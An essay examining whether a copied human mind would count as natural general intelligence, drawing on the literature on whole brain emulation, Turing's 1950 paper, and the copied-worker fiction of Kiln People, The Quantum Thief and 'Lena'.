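# Would a copied human mind count as natural general intelligence in a machine?

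## The proposal to copy a person's mind and put it to work

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer or another artificial medium. Researchers working toward it usually call it whole brain emulation. Nobody has done it for a human or a mouse. People have wanted it for reasons that include outliving the body and testing psychiatric treatments without a patient. Another proposal is to put the copy to work. A copy of a competent adult ought to be able to do whatever that adult can do, and computers duplicate files easily. The strongest claim is that a human mind, faithfully copied into a machine, would be natural general intelligence in machine form.

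*Natural General Intelligence* is also the title of a 2023 book by Christopher Summerfield, an experimental psychologist at Oxford. He uses the phrase to mean human cognition and intelligence, as Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart explain in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). Summerfield argues that people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with roughly human breadth of ability, though the definition is unsettled) should learn from the natural kind. Many other animals also evolved such generality, according to TORCH's *Book at Lunchtime*, an Oxford page about the book. Copying a brain is a much stricter task than learning from one, but the phrase's meaning carries over well enough. Natural general intelligence is the broad problem-solving ability that people have through evolution and upbringing, and the claim is that a copy would have it too.

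For that to be right, five things have to be true, and any one of them can fail while the other four hold.

1. The copy is artificial, since people made it, yet its intelligence still counts as natural. Someone who reserves "natural" for what grows in living tissue will deny this however well the copy works.
2. The intelligence is general. A perfect copy of a contract lawyer knows contract law and has that lawyer's gaps. If one person's range falls short of general intelligence, so does the copy's.
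3. The intelligence survives a change of substrate, the material or device in which a mind runs: brain tissue in a person, chips in a computer. Ability might survive the move and consciousness might not.
4. The copy is exact enough to work. The economist Robin Hanson, whose essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) treated copied people as a labour force, expected models that got details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong to go crazy or attempt suicide.
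5. Somebody can have the copy and use it as a machine. If the copy is a person with a right to refuse, its user has hired somebody and owns nothing.

The more completely a copy reproduces a person, including the person's wish to stop working at the end of the day, the weaker the case for treating it as equipment that is always available.

### What there is to copy

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Most have a cell body, dendrites that receive messages from other neurons, and an axon, a fibre that carries the cell's own signals away. Neurons communicate with one another at contact points called synapses (BrainFacts, *The Neuron*, 2012). In *The Human Connectome*, Sporns, Tononi and Kötter (2005) proposed the word "connectome" for a full description of the elements and connections that make up the human brain's network. In discussions of uploading, it usually means a map of which neurons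 connect to which others.

The standard plan for turning such a map into a working mind comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. Engineers scan a particular brain in detail, interpret the scan to build a software model, and run the model. The model combines a database of low-level facts about that brain (the shapes of its neurons and the places, sizes and types of its synapses) with local rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. The computer applies these rules to every part repeatedly. Nobody programs abilities such as grammar or tact directly. If the parts and the rules are right, running the model should produce the person's abilities, though the engineers may never learn how.

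A wiring diagram probably isn't enough on its own. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also calls for recordings of live brain activity, because a list of connections does not show how fast neurons fire, in what patterns, or how strongly each synapse acts. Researchers can use some of these recordings to help set the model's parameters and hold back others to test whether the finished model predicts them. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body to supply it with sensations and carry out its movements.

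### Three ways to upload someone

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a procedure for each of three routes to uploading a mind. In destructive uploading, which the brain does not survive, technicians freeze the brain and analyse it layer by layer. They record the neurons and other relevant components in each layer and how they are connected, then load everything into a computer model.

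Gradual uploading replaces the brain a piece at a time while the person remains alive. A tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns its connections and how to simulate its behaviour, and then takes its place. The device repeats this with other neurons until no biological ones remain. By then, the processing may have moved by radio link to a computer elsewhere.

Non-destructive uploading leaves the original brain intact. The same tiny devices might record neurons without replacing them, or a scanner might one day capture the activity of neurons and synapses from outside the skull. Chalmers did not foresee such a scanner in the near future, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe two obstacles. Each arterial pulse moves the tissue of a living brain, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats, and the diffusion of water molecules keeps magnetic resonance imaging from resolving anything finer than about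 7.7 micrometres. The participants in the Oxford workshop thought a scan would have to resolve 5 nanometres in two of its three dimensions, about 1,500 times finer. Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that gradual replacement would come first, because a device would have to scan a living, changing organ and interface with it seamlessly at the same time.

So the first uploads, if there are any, will probably destroy the original person's brain, leaving no original to object to how others use the copy. If an upload is non-destructive, the original and the copy both exist afterward. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave, and finds it natural to say that BioDave has rights to Dave's possessions and friends that DigiDave lacks. Hanson similarly assumes that when an imaginary contract lawyer agrees to be copied, the original keeps the painting, the spouse and the job, while the copy starts from scratch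 and so needs to earn a living.

### Emulation and simulation

A system that only sounded like a person would not count as a copy of that person's mind. Zanichelli and colleagues mark the difference by separating "simulation" from "emulation," two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches the original's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, but it doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, while "copy" can mean anything people build to reproduce a particular mind, by either method.

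The distinction goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom, who also give it a mathematical form. Suppose the original has an internal state x, which changes under inputs I according to a rule f, and which yields outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first system if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first system if it simulates it and F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two systems that have matched on every output so far can still follow different rules, and a new input may expose the difference.

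Read strictly, the definition would probably exclude every copy of a brain, because two chaotic systems diverge after even the smallest difference in starting conditions, and a circuit of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then do something the original might well have done, though not necessarily the same thing, just as the original might act differently if it faced the same situation again.

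Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from text) trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and stated opinions. It is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the actual memory trace or report that there was none.

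The example shows that a copy's close resemblance to a person in familiar situations is weak evidence that it will resemble them in unfamiliar ones. But it is a thought experiment, and a diary records little about a person. It does not settle how much of a given job is covered by what the person has already written down, which may be a good deal for some jobs.

An emulation can also be of poor quality. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a "minimal brain emulation", a baseline that covers such things as the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, and plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections with experience. A model that meets the baseline has the right kind of internal structure to be a candidate. Researchers measure how faithful it is separately, by comparing its predictions with a biological reference. An employer might reasonably prefer a good simulation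 to a poor emulation.

### Where the proposal came from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing brain cells one by one with synthetic parts. Ralph Merkle attempted the first careful technical analysis in 1989, and the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized neuron-by-neuron replacement in *Mind Children*. Hanson was the first to ask, in a 1994 essay, how copyable minds would affect an economy.

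Hanson supposes that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks there is, so computers match the brain's raw power well before anyone can write software to match its abilities. Hanson also supposes that neuroscientists learn to predict how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact. They could then take a brain apart, identify every unit along with its state and connections, and rebuild the whole as a program. Hanson compares this to porting software, which means moving an existing program to a new machine. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. The copies would already be adult and trained, and investors would pay to make more of them until wages fell toward the lowest that any capable copy would accept.

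Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into a list of engineering requirements and a scale of success. The scale runs from a parts list and a complete scan up to an emulation recognisably like one individual. Above that are three further achievements: a copy that can perform all the tasks of some normally human job, a copy with conscious experience of the same kind as the original's, and a copy that is a continuation of the same person. They hold that the first of these does not appear to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions. But they describe all three as poorly understood and hard to test for, and they concentrate on the levels below. Their roadmap therefore stops just short of the job-performing copy that the claim about work requires.

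Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that brain emulation has been achieved. An "em" is a brain emulation with the mental habits of the human it came from. The book assumes that ems are cheap to make and can be copied and run at different speeds. It also assumes that nobody can usefully reorganise them beyond a few tweaks, so they remain recognisably human. Hanson then applies standard economics to a world in which copying one trained em produces a million workers.

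The proposal was appealing because it promised general intelligence without anyone having to understand intelligence first. In Mandelbaum's reconstruction of the reasoning (*Everything and More*, 2022), a full understanding of the mind looked hopelessly distant, while mapping a brain's wiring looked like a very large engineering job that people were already making progress on.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders would need some understanding of how the brain functions, both to recognise which data matter and to test the result. Mandelbaum doubts that the wiring diagram captures everything relevant about a mind. If finer chemical detail matters too, it is no longer clear how big the engineering job would be.

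Engineered AI has also arrived before uploads, the reverse of the order Hanson considered. Around the year 2000, as Belkin recalls in *Lena, or the road not taken*, uploads and an AI able to pass for human in conversation seemed like equally remote science fiction. Machine learning has since produced digital intelligence, but complete connectomes are still confined to small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first human brain could plausibly run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years. Such a copy would be looking for work in an economy that already has engineered AI.

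## Copied workers in Kiln People, The Quantum Thief and "Lena"

Science fiction writers have described economies that run on copied people in far more detail than engineers have. In these three works, copying succeeds, but the copies work under different terms. In David Brin's *Kiln People* (2002), a copy lives for one day, and the original may keep the copy's memories. In Hannu Rajaniemi's novel *The Quantum Thief* (2010), thieves steal minds for forced labour, while the citizens of one Martian city take turns serving as its machinery. In "Lena" (2021), a short story by qntm, the pen name of Sam Hughes, industry keeps using a brain scan after its subject wants it deleted.

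### A day's work in clay

In the near future of Brin's *Kiln People*, a machine reads a pattern from a person, which Kirkus Reviews calls the "Soul Standing Wave", and imprints it on a body of baked clay. The resulting golem, or "ditto", wakes with its maker's exact memories. Mark Olson's review describes it realising, with a curse, that today it is the copy. About 24 hours later the body breaks down into slurry. If the ditto gets home first, the original can "inload" it, copying the day's memories back into the living brain, and then remembers having been in both places. Albert Morris, the private detective at the centre of the book, can follow a suspect across town and stay in bed on the same day.

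The clay comes in grades, marked by colour. Hal Finney (2002), a cryptographer who wrote a long critique of the novel, lists them. Grays are general-purpose and come closest to the human original. Blacks concentrate better than their makers. Greens and reds have simpler, less imaginative minds and do menial work. So Brin's copies are only approximate, and some of the differences are improvements.

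A copy that wakes up in a clay body with a day to live goes to work mostly because its memories can be inloaded into Morris. Morris decides in the morning that one of him will run the errands, and the copy remembers making that decision. If it gets home in time, Morris will remember its day as his own, so evening looks to the copy less like death than like going home and changing bodies.

But once the work is finished, the original decides whether to inload. In a passage that Brin reproduces on his website, the narrator says most people refuse if they suspect the ditto had a bad time. The copies with the worst jobs are therefore the least likely to be remembered. Morris, unusually, has taken back the memories of copies that were shot, crushed or drowned, and the narrator believes that whoever makes a creature is responsible for it.

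As Finney describes it, most factory workers make a golem in the morning, send it to the plant and let it die there without the reward, because nobody wants the memory of another identical shift. The golem starts work knowing it has no continuation to look forward to. Finney finds two explanations in the novel for why golems accept this. One is that people put up with being property while they are clay because they enjoy the privileges of being human the rest of the time. The other, which Brin only hints at, is that the copying process builds fatalism into the golem's mind. Finney thinks the first is no excuse for hurting anyone, and that the second only shifts the blame to whoever makes the copy.

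The second explanation also makes the copy less exact. If a machinist would not normally agree to die at six o'clock for a day's pay, a copy that does agree differs from the machinist in a very important way, however well it runs the lathe. An unaltered copy might conceivably work out of loyalty to the original, who needs the wage, just as people make sacrifices for their families. But that is a lot to ask every weekday, and the novel's whole factory workforce depends on it.

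Early in the book Morris makes two grays and a green. Kirkus Reviews describes the green as a poor copy that goes "frankie", the novel's word for a ditto that strikes out on its own. Brin's characters treat this as a defect in the imprinting, but it's at least as easy to see it as the most lifelike behaviour in the book, since many people with one day left to live wouldn't spend it on errands. An employer who judged copies by their obedience would keep the grays and discard the green, which might be the better likeness. In the novel, though, Morris eventually lets the green, by then called Frankie, take over his human body, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes.

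The original pattern is valuable in this world, so people steal it. The case that starts Morris's troubles involves a ring that makes bootleg copies of a famous actress. Bootlegging is a minor part of Brin's plot but a whole industry in Rajaniemi's solar system.

### Stolen minds and public service on Mars

In *The Quantum Thief*, a gogol is an uploaded mind, usually one that someone else runs as labour. The name refers to Nikolai Gogol, whose *Dead Souls* follows a man who buys dead serfs still listed on the census. The biggest users of gogols are the Sobornost, a civilisation of uploads ruled by the Founders, who were once human. The Sobornost copy minds in enormous numbers and use them for any task that needs intelligence.

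The Founders need overseers for that many workers, and they use copies of themselves. Throughout the trilogy that begins with this novel, Rajaniemi gives each Founder a core desire that does not change, anchored in a formative memory that also serves as a password. Chen, for instance, saw their father murdered and has been at war with death ever since. A copy that still wants what the first Founder wanted counts as the same person, so the others can trust it, but it can never come to want anything else. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a similar arrangement, derived from economics, in which ems trust copies of the same human more than people today trust their families.

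New gogols come partly from theft. The novel's young detective, Isidore Beautrelet, first appears investigating the murder of a chocolatier whose mind gogol pirates have taken. The victims of such thefts leave no original behind to complain. Copying makes any rare skill more valuable to a thief, because a pirate's customer can run as many copies of the chocolatier as the hardware allows, for as long as it runs, while a kidnapper would get only one worker, who has to be fed.

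The chocolatier lives in the Oubliette, a city that walks across Mars and uses uploaded minds as workers. Each citizen wears a Watch that counts down a balance of Time, which is also the local money. When the balance reaches zero, the citizen's human body dies and officials called Resurrection Men move the mind into a machine. The citizen then joins the Quiet, the workers who carry, maintain and defend the city. After a term of service, the citizen gets a human body again and a new allowance of Time. Citizens who spend more run out of Time and return to service sooner.

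The Quiet's labor is closer to conscription than to slavery, and the incentives are better than in Brin's factories. The Oubliette moves a mind from one body to another, so no second person stays behind at leisure. Citizens who want the Quiet worked harder would face the same treatment when their own turn came. In *Kiln People*, the original can escape the consequences by declining the copy's memory.

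Rajaniemi then undermines the citizens' consent. They store their memories in a shared system, the exomemory, which a hidden group called the cryptarchs can alter. People have accepted the bargain based on a history that somebody else edited. The arrangement could work just as smoothly without real consent, which suggests that its success is poor evidence of agreement when the managers control what the workers remember.

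### A standard workload

qntm's story "Lena" is written as an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, a snapshot of the brain of a neurology graduate student named Miguel Acevedo. Researchers at the University of New Mexico take the snapshot in 2031, and it is the first human scan to run on a computer without quickly crashing. The title comes from Lena Forsén, whose photograph engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. A commenter in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the story on the website MetaFilter, points out that they did so without her consent and later against her explicit wishes.

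Acevedo consents to the scan and, for some years, to each copy sent to other laboratories. By 2049 people are sharing the file without his permission. He goes to court in the United States and loses, and MMAcevedo becomes the most widely copied brain image in the world. Late in life he calls the scan his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted. By the time of the article, the copies have lived a combined 152 billion subjective years or more.

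Operators like MMAcevedo because it is cheerful. Most later uploads boot into confusion and then terror because the people scanned knew what happens to uploads, and operators have to use coercive procedures such as "red-washing" to make them work. Acevedo was scanned before there was an upload industry to fear, so he wakes up excited and wants to know which experiment he is in.

Operators keep him that way with carefully chosen lies. They tell him that it is the second quarter of 2033, because an earlier year makes him suspicious of how good the virtual environment is, and a year in the 2040s or later leads him to ask complicated questions about what has changed. They say that the biological Acevedo is too busy to meet him. When a task requires the true date, they say that his original is enjoying retirement, because news of the death makes him withdraw. According to the article, MMAcevedo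 has a duty cycle of 99.4 per cent on suitable work, meaning that almost none of his running time is spent persuading him to cooperate.

On menial jobs such as operating warehouse drones, a running copy's performance declines after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and it revolts within about another hundred. Even with ideal care, it develops dementia at a subjective age of 59, and heavy workloads bring on other mental illnesses within a year or two. Operators can delete a worn-out copy and start a new one from the file, whose memories end in 2031.

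That remedy causes a slower problem, which qntm calls "context drift". The file never changes, so MMAcevedo knows nothing of the decades since the scan. By the 2060s it is measurably worse at analysing businesses and writing reports, and by 2075 its English and Spanish are slightly old-fashioned and its users have to reword their instructions. Some operators have trained copies in other languages, but the training takes subjective years and leaves the copies exhausted or rebellious.

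### What each arrangement costs its owner

Rajaniemi's two arrangements differ enough to need separate columns.

| | Dittos in *Kiln People* | Gogols in *The Quantum Thief* | The Quiet in *The Quantum Thief* | MMAcevedo in "Lena" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Baked clay body | Computers | Machine bodies | Computers, with a virtual environment |
| Exactness | Depends on the grade; grays come closest, greens are simpler | Whole minds, which an owner can alter | The citizen's own mind, fitted to a machine | Complete in the full file; smaller versions lack most or all of his memories |
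| Lifespan | About a day | No fixed limit | One term of service | Dementia at 59 with ideal care; the oldest reached 145 |
| Does memory return to the original? | Only if the original chooses | No | The mind itself goes back to a human body | No |
| Consent | The original decides, and the copy remembers deciding | None, if pirates took the mind | A rule for all citizens, who have a falsified history | Given for the scan and early copies, later withdrawn |
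| Owner | The original | Whoever runs the mind, chiefly the Sobornost | The city | In practice, anyone with the file |

The rows on lifespan and memory show that a worker who keeps learning also keeps accumulating reasons to object, a problem these owners each solve differently. Brin's system avoids it by making a fresh copy every morning from someone who has slept, talked to friends and read the news. The copy is up to date and has no grievance from before that morning. But the system needs a living original who keeps up with the world, and a factory hand who never inloads never gets better at the job.

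MMAcevedo's operators need no living original. Restarting the copy from the 2031 scan keeps it reliably good-humoured but also leaves it decades behind. If they let a copy study, it catches up and becomes hard to manage. The Founders want overseers who stay loyal for ages, so they give up the possibility that an overseer might come to see things differently. The Oubliette lets its workers change, but makes their service temporary and then gives them their lives back.

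So the stories give a reason to doubt that one copy could be fully up to date, permanently willing and under someone else's control at the same time, though they don't prove it's impossible. An owner might find a person who likes the work and goes on liking it, and "Lena" mentions images made specially for menial tasks that stay docile for thousands of hours. The doubt is strongest for jobs that demand continual learning, which probably include many of the jobs that someone would want general intelligence for.

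The row on consent shows a similar pattern. Acevedo's value depends on his ignorance of what would happen to him, and the industry that exploits this ignorance makes it harder to find anyone else like him. Each new scandal makes the next generation of scans less useful. If copied labour depended on cheerful volunteers, an employer's treatment of early copies would affect the later supply, even if the employer had no interest in ethics.

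### What the authors take for granted

Brin's premise requires the mind to be a single pattern that a machine can copy from one body to another. Finney objects that the brain has dozens of specialised regions, each adapted to its function, and calls it absurd that copying a wave into clay would bring the clay to intelligent life. In Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, by contrast, even a nanometre-scale scan is only the first step. Inloading requires even more than imprinting, because it has to write a day's experience into a living brain without disturbing what is already there. Finney also doubts the clay bodies, which breathe oxygen but have no circulatory system to carry it.

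Rajaniemi is more careful with physics, and much of what sounds invented in his books, such as the use of quantum entanglement in games and auctions, has a basis in published research. But he does not explain how uploading works, even though the Resurrection Men in the Oubliette move minds from flesh to machine and back as a routine public service.

The hard technical problem in "Lena" is solved by the end of the first paragraph, since this scan runs without the cascading errors that crashed earlier ones. The article then gives convincing file sizes. The original takes up 974.3 pebibytes, and later engineers compress it without loss to 6.75 tebibytes, about 148,000 times smaller. Cruder versions fit in less than one tebibyte and omit most or all of Acevedo's memories. For anyone planning to use copies as labour, this is the boldest assumption in the story, because it requires that a person's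 skill at, say, analysing a company's accounts can survive without memories of the life in which they acquired it. Perhaps some of it can, since people with severe amnesia often keep skills they learned earlier, though they haven't lost a large part of their brain's stored state as the cruder copies have.

In all three stories, copied humans are also the best general-purpose workers available. Nobody in "Lena" asks why a company would run a moody graduate student to write reports when it could use software designed for the purpose. That question would have seemed less pressing in 2002 or 2010 than it does now, when engineered AI has arrived before copied minds. If copied humans aren't the best workers available, the stories lose much of their economic logic, because an employer with software that does the work and never revolts has little reason to deceive Acevedo about the date.

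### What fiction is evidence of

Stoddard (2002), another reviewer of *Kiln People*, describes the classic method of science fiction as taking a single new idea, usually one that science suggests, and exploring its consequences as logically as possible. Philosophers' thought experiments work similarly, but a novel has to fill in more details, such as who pays for the clay and what happens to a copy that can't get home.

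That detail makes a story a fair test of whether an arrangement is coherent. A novelist who sends a copy to work has to describe the copy's morning, which can reveal what the proposal left out. Brin's factory workers lack the reward that motivates other dittos, so he has to hint at an altered mind to explain why they work. The test can miss problems, because a good storyteller can carry readers past a contradiction, and it took a reader as stubborn as Finney to ask about the oxygen.

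Stories are also good at revealing incentives that a plan leaves out. The original's temptation to refuse a bad memory and the pirate's interest in a chocolatier both follow from who benefits and who decides. Neither depends on clay or Martian cryptography, so a reader can check the reasoning without believing in the technology. An economist could have reached the same conclusions, and Hanson did reach some of them.

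These three stories give very little evidence of how often copied workers would be involved in theft, deception or revolt. Brin and Rajaniemi were writing crime stories, which need crimes, and "Lena" would hold little interest if Acevedo's experience were pleasant. Hanson at least tries to describe the typical case in his book.

Readers also disagree about what the stories are about. In 2022 qntm published a follow-up essay titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading", and much of the MetaFilter discussion concerns the exploitation of living people whom technology hides from their customers. "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not," one commenter wrote. Another replied to a similar remark that some good science fiction really does speculate about future problems, and that such speculation is worthwhile. Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* also features uploaded minds, said in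 the same discussion that he gets fan mail from people who think its future is a utopia, although 99.9 per cent of humanity is extinct by the end.

If qntm's real subject is present-day labour, the most believable part of "Lena" is its account of how the operators behave, which the history of work supports. The story is no evidence that anyone could make the scan, because a writer can describe a perfect upload just as easily whether it is fifty years away or impossible.

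The copies' psychology is the hardest part to judge. Finney could not believe that people would care so little about dying just because they were in clay bodies that day, while Brin evidently found it believable enough to base a fictional society on it. Both were guessing how a person would react to a situation no one has been in. An actual copy's reaction would depend partly on how the copying was done and on whether its makers had left the fear of death intact.

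## Natural or artificial: how to classify the copy

Brin's dittos are made in a kiln and MMAcevedo is a computer file, so both are artificial. But their intelligence is ordinary human intelligence, which nobody designed. "Artificial" has at least four meanings, and a copied mind is artificial in only some of them, so "natural general intelligence in machine form" need not be a contradiction.

- *Made on purpose.* People deliberately produced this particular thing. An oak that a forester planted is artificial in this weak sense.
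- *Invented.* People worked out the design. Somebody invented the bicycle, but nobody invented the oak.
- *Non-biological.* The thing consists of metal, plastic or silicon, where its natural counterpart consists of living tissue.
- *Imitation.* The thing looks like something that it isn't, as a silk rose does.

In *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Sokolowski (1988) uses flowers and light to distinguish imitations from man-made things that are real. Artificial flowers are paper that can be mistaken for flowers. Artificial light comes from a device people built as a substitute for daylight, but it is real light. Similarly, a car really moves, while the "wood" panelling inside it is plastic that looks like wood from a certain angle. Critics of artificial intelligence think "artificial" means what it does in "artificial flowers", while supporters think it means what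 it does in "artificial light".

Anyone can see that a lamp gives light, but thinking is harder to detect. Sokolowski points out that even a human in conversation may be reciting by rote, and a machine's typed answers are only limited evidence of thought. An upload, unlike a chatbot, is an emulation and not just a simulation, so someone who suspects that it only imitates thought can check its inner workings. That doesn't settle the question, though. The philosopher John Searle, for example, accepted that a man-made machine could think but denied that running a program would be enough.

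The answer may also depend on what someone wants from the copy. If a copied lawyer spots a clause that would have ruined a client, the client is safe regardless of what happened inside the machine. Artificial competence is still competence, much as artificial light is still light. This is less true of companionship, since a widow who learned that her husband's copy felt nothing might reasonably conclude that she had been talking to an imitation.

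### Turing and the person grown from a skin cell

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether an interrogator, reading typed answers, could tell them from people. For this test, he wanted a definition of "machine" that would permit every kind of engineering technique. It would include machines that work even though their builders can't satisfactorily explain how, having built them largely by experiment, but exclude "men born in the usual manner".

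It is hard to satisfy all three. Turing considered requiring the engineers to be all of one sex, so that they couldn't have a child together and present it as their machine. But he thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person from a single cell of somebody's skin. That would be a great feat of biology, but we wouldn't be inclined to call it constructing a thinking machine. So he gave up the wish to permit every technique and allowed only digital computers, which had prompted the interest in the question anyway.

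"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" restricts the machines in its imitation game to digital computers, so an upload running on one would qualify. The upload also fits the paper's aim of including machines that their builders can't explain, because engineers could make one without learning how it thinks. Yet its design is at least as inherited as that of a person grown from a skin cell, a case the paper doesn't count as building a thinking machine. The upload would inherit the donor's education as well as the traits that came from the donor's genes, while the person would inherit only the genes.

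Turing (1950) considered ways of building a mind other than copying one. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the whole program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. It seemed quicker to program something like a child's mind and then teach it. An adult mind, he wrote, results from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. An experimenter would choose the child machine's initial state by trying one design after another, using judgment in place of natural selection, and teachers would then educate the machine. An upload instead copies the results of one person's initial state, education and other experience.

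Someone might object that a brain can't run on a digital computer. Turing conceded that the nervous system doesn't jump between separate states as a digital computer does, and that a small error in measuring the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next. But he thought a computer could still give the right sort of answer. If an interrogator asked a continuous calculating machine for the value of pi, a digital computer couldn't predict exactly what that machine would type. It could, however, choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for the brain's own noise relies on much the same idea.

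Turing says we wouldn't be inclined to count the person grown from skin as a thinking machine, but he doesn't explain why. The reason might be the living material, or that nobody assembled anything, because the cell divided and grew by itself. In either case, an upload is a proper thinking machine, since engineers put it together from data and it runs on chips. But the reason might instead be that nobody had worked out how to make something think, because the biologists started with a cell that already contained the instructions. Uploading would then have the same fault, because its engineers start with a brain that can already think.

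Accepting machines that their own builders can't explain counts against this last reading, since it would then be inconsistent to reject an upload merely because its makers don't understand it. Still, failing to understand your own experiment is different from failing to understand something you copied. A reader who gives that difference much weight will see uploading as an impressive feat of copying, but not as the construction of a mind.

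The restriction to digital computers isn't quite a restriction on material, either. For Turing, a digital computer normally has a store, a unit that carries out operations, and a control that ensures that instructions are obeyed in the right order. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage planned one using wheels and cards. The restriction would admit a digital computer built from living cells but exclude an upload running on a brain-like analogue device.

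### Who counts an upload as AI

Writers on how powerful machines might arrive tend to classify uploads as AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that AI of at least human level is coming because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be AI. Chalmers measures intelligence here entirely by behaviour, which sets aside whether the emulation's intelligence is real or only an imitation, as paper flowers are of flowers.

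Chalmers draws an explicit line between natural and artificial only when he discusses enhanced brains, whose status he finds less obvious. He stipulates that a system counts as artificial if its cognitive system has non-biological components, such as brain implants, and he offers DNA-based composition as a rough test of what is biological. A brain enhanced with drugs or genetic engineering may have no such components, and he leaves that case open.

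Chalmers's definition of "artificial" is a stipulation, so it can't be false, but it can be awkward outside its intended purpose. It also covers technologically extended minds, so a forgetful person who relies on a phone to remember appointments might already count as artificial. That doesn't weaken an argument about whether intelligence will far exceed the present human level. The definition would be a poor way to decide who is human, but Chalmers doesn't use it for that. He expects people with such enhancements to still count as human, at least in the near term, so in his usage a system can be both human and artificial.

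The physicist Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, lists three major paths to AGI. Programmers can devise the algorithms from the ground up, borrow key features of the brain's architecture to produce what Eth calls neuromorphic AGI, or upload a particular person. A simulation of a generic human brain falls somewhere between the last two. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, arranges approaches to AGI along a similar range, from "completely unnatural techniques", such as old-fashioned hand-written AI, to uploading, "the extreme of biological imitation".

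Both authors call everything on their lists artificial, so they can't mean that people invented the design. They seem to mean that people made the system and that it runs on a computer. Their classification doesn't depend on thinking that uploads are a good idea. Someone who opposes emulation research, fearing that half-finished emulations would speed up dangerous AI, could still grant that a finished emulation would be AGI of a sort.

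The neuroscientist Randal Koene has a different purpose. In *Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014), he describes the goal as "a machine mind, as it were" and accepts that the work is clearly related to AI, but his objective is to make individual human minds independent of a single substrate. People who want this hope to go on living, or to help others do so, and have no particular interest in creating a new kind of worker.

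The same running program could satisfy everyone discussed here, so Koene and Eth could agree about what an upload is, but they would disagree about which failures matter. If a scan lost everything that made the subject a particular person but left a capable generic mind, Eth could count the result as a kind of AGI, while Koene would consider it a failure because the person had not been preserved.

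### Six cases

The four senses come apart when applied to real and imagined cases.

| Case | Made on purpose? | Invented? | Non-biological? | Imitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Neurons grown in a dish | Yes | The cells, no; the set-up and training, yes | Partly: living cells on a chip | No, though the abilities are very small |
| A brain replaced part by part | The parts, yes; the person, no | No | More with each part, and in the end completely | Disputed |
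| An upload | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| A heavily edited upload | Yes | More with each edit | Yes | Disputed, and a worse likeness of the person |
| A language model trained on human text | Yes | Mostly, though it learned from human writing | Yes | Its skills are real; whether it has a mind is disputed |

The clone is the most natural of the six, but it is useless as a copy because a clone of a contract lawyer starts life as a baby who knows no law. How natural a copy is doesn't determine how closely it resembles the original, and an employer who wants the lawyer's skills needs a close resemblance.

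Neurons in a dish are almost the reverse of an upload, because the material is natural and people invented the arrangement. Engineers have already built computers from cells like Turing's skin cell, though the result is far from a person. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) describes the CL1, which uses neurons grown from donors' skin or blood cells. Its makers had earlier taught a cluster of about 800,000 neurons to play the video game Pong. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports that Singapore unveiled a server rack containing 16 million human neurons in August 2026. A human brain has about 5,000 times as many.

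These devices have no agreed name. The manufacturer, Cortical Labs, advertises "Artificial Actual Intelligence" and contrasts its real neurons with traditional AI. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* instead uses "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" for systems that people deliberately assemble from biological and silicon parts to produce goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behaviour. In *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) asked other researchers to help agree on terms.

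The dish of cells playing Pong helps to check what someone means by "natural". A person who calls uploads artificial because they run on chips should find the dish more natural than an upload. Many people would reject that, since a whole human mind with its memories and habits seems much closer to natural intelligence than a layer of cells does. If so, they are classifying by organisation rather than material.

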